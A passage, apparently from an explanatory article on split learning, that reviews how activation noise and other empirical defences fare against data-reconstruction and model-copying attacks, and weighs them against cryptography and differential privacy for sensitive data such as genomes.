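|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.28% | 74.52% | 0.036 |
| 0.1 | 79.80% | 77.79% | 0.086 |
| 0.3 | 79.90% | 79.00% | 0.211 |
| 0.5 | 80.07% | 79.45% | 0.369 |

The strongest noise made the reconstruction error ten times as large but almost closed the gap between the stolen copy and the real model. Gao and Zhang suggest that noise slows the real model's training, which makes it easier for the copy to match it. Another possible reason is that a server model trained on noisy activations tolerates small errors, including those of an imitation client. A company that tested only reconstruction would wrongly conclude that the noise protected its model from theft.

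How much a defence degrades a model also depends on what one measures. In one of the experiments that Politis and Pappas reviewed, a language model's loss rose by only 0.034, within the allowed limit, but its share of correct answer tokens fell from 34.79% to 18.15%.

### When is a cheap defence good enough?

An empirical defence is reasonable when cryptography is too slow and the likely alternative is no protection. A small device that can't encrypt thousands of activations per example may be able to run LightSplit, which needs one extra matrix multiplication and reduces traffic. The defence should also match the threat. An empirical defence might be enough against an honest-but-curious server that has few similar images, if a blurred reconstruction would do little harm.

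How long the data stay sensitive is just as important. A server can store activations and attack them years later, and the client can't take them back. Attacks also get better over time, as when SDAR improved on PCAT. A patient's genome will still be sensitive when a better attack appears, though a shop's purchase records may be worthless by then. Secret shares avoid this risk as long as the servers don't collude.

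For genomes or medical scans, the client should therefore accept the overhead of cryptography or keep training local. Differential privacy is a possible compromise because its guarantee also covers future attacks, but strong noise on activations lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points in Wang and colleagues' tests. Noise on a secure sum can be much smaller. If the main concern is a server copying the client model, neither NoPeek nor noise is a good choice, because PCAT worked against both.
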